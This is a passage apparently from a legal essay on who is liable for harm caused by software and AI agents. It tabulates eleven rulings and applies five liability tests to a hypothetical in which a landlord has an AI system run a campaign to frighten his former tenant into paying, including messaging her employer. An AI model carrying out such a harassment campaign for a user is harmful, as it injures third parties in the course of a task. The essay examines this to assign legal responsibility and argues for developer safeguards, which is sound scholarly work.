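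| Feature | Five rulings against the company | Six rulings in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| The software chose the thing the plaintiff complained about | 3 | 4 |
| A careful company could have foreseen this kind of harm | 5 | 4, with *Patterson* and *Doe* uncertain |
| The company could have stepped in while people were using the software | 5 | 5 |
| The company's marketing was important evidence | 1 | 0 |
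| The law required knowledge, intent or entry into a computer, or Section 230 protected the company | 0 | 5 |
| A person who understood what they were doing brought about the result on purpose | 0 | 6 |

Autonomy explains very little about the outcomes. Companies won with software that made many choices, such as feeds and the Assistant, and lost with Autopilot and infinite scroll. Control after release explains no more, because almost every company in the table was still running its software or could have changed it. Marketing mattered only in *Benavides*, where it helped justify punitive damages, though it will matter more in the suits that state attorneys general have brought against OpenAI for deceiving consumers.

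The harm was foreseeable in every case the companies lost, but also in most of the cases they won. Foreseeability therefore looks necessary for holding a developer liable, but not sufficient. Its influence is clearer in negligence and design-defect claims that Section 230 does not bar. The juries in *Benavides* and *K.G.M.* found against companies that had good reason to expect the harm, and the *Patterson* majority ruled for companies because it thought the harm was not foreseeable. *Patterson* was decided by one vote, so foreseeability may describe the judges' conclusion better than it explains it.

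The wording of the law explains the outcomes much better. The best evidence comes from cases where the software stayed the same and the legal claim changed. Workday defeated claims that it intentionally discriminated, aided its customers' discrimination and acted as an employment agency, but not the claim that it was the employers' agent under statutes that do not always require intent. Tesla defeated the manufacturing-defect and misrepresentation claims but lost on design and warnings. Outcomes also depend on the court. The Third and Ninth Circuits read the same words of Section 230 differently in cases about harmful posts recommended by TikTok's and Facebook's feeds.

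A system's autonomy still matters when a court has to decide whose choice something was. Judge Lin relied on it to distinguish Workday's software from a spreadsheet, and the Third Circuit relied on it in its treatment of videos that TikTok had picked without a request. In negligence cases, autonomy can also make misuse easier to foresee, as it did with Autopilot.

The last row of the table separates the rulings perfectly. The company won whenever an informed person brought about the result on purpose, which supports Herbosch more than any of the five tests. But with 11 rulings, one can probably find some feature that separates them in hindsight, and only the *Patterson* majority relied mainly on this one. The older law on locks and storerooms also weighs against making this feature a rule, since a landlord whose broken door let a killer in could be liable for a planned murder.

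The decided cases also do not include the combination that matters most for AI agents, in which a user intends harm and the system works out how to do it. Coscia intended harm but had the method written for him, while the Assistant worked out the method for customers who only wanted to shop. The lawsuits over the shootings in Florida and British Columbia, and over the stalking of Jane Doe, come closest, but none has reached a verdict.

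### What the tests would do for Ruth

Cole's attempts to frighten $1,800 out of Ruth, his former tenant, include that combination in the third version.

| Test | Cole writes, system sends | System writes, Cole approves | System runs the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | Tool use; Cole is responsible | Mostly tool use; the developer is liable only if the design was defective | Collaborative planning; the developer may also be liable for letting the system contact people without a check |
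| Interface | Cole | Mainly Cole | Responsibility moves towards the developer |
| Abungu | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | The developer owed Ruth a duty if her distress counts as personal injury; a jury decides the rest |
| Gervais and Nay | Only Cole's intent matters | Mainly Cole's intent | The system's conduct looks intentional, but someone must decide whose intent it was |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Cole's arrow is heavy, the developer's light | Cole's is heavy; the developer's depends on its safeguards | Cole's is heavy, and the developer's is too if its safeguards were weak |
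| Herbosch | Cole | Cole, and the developer for a bad design | Cole for his aim, and the developer for a bad design |

Cole is responsible under every test that covers the first version. The second version raises a design question that product law can already handle. The tests give different results for the campaign.

Under Yao's four questions, the campaign was not drift. Cole set the goal, and messaging Ruth's employer was a way of reaching it. But Yao wrote the contractor rule with harmless goals in mind, such as a speaking slot. If a court applied it mechanically to Cole, he could say that he had left the method to the system. The law should reject that excuse, as it would from a landlord who hired a man to frighten a tenant.

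Interface's scale has a similar weakness. The more of the harassment Cole delegates, the higher the system's level and the smaller his share of the responsibility, so he could owe less for launching a campaign than for typing one threat himself. Interface warns against letting users off entirely, which limits this problem but doesn't settle how large his share should be. Mukherjee and Chang avoid the problem because the developer's heavy arrow doesn't make Cole's any lighter. But their arrows aren't percentages, so a jury comparing fault would still have to turn two heavy arrows into shares of Ruth's damages.

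For agents like Heyneman's, Yao most strongly recommends asking the user to confirm before a high-risk step. That would have protected Heyneman, who didn't want the sponsorship, but it would do almost nothing for Ruth, because Cole wants the threats and would click "yes". Only the developer can build in the safeguards that could protect her, such as refusing to message a tenant's employer about a private debt, or stopping when the recipient complains.
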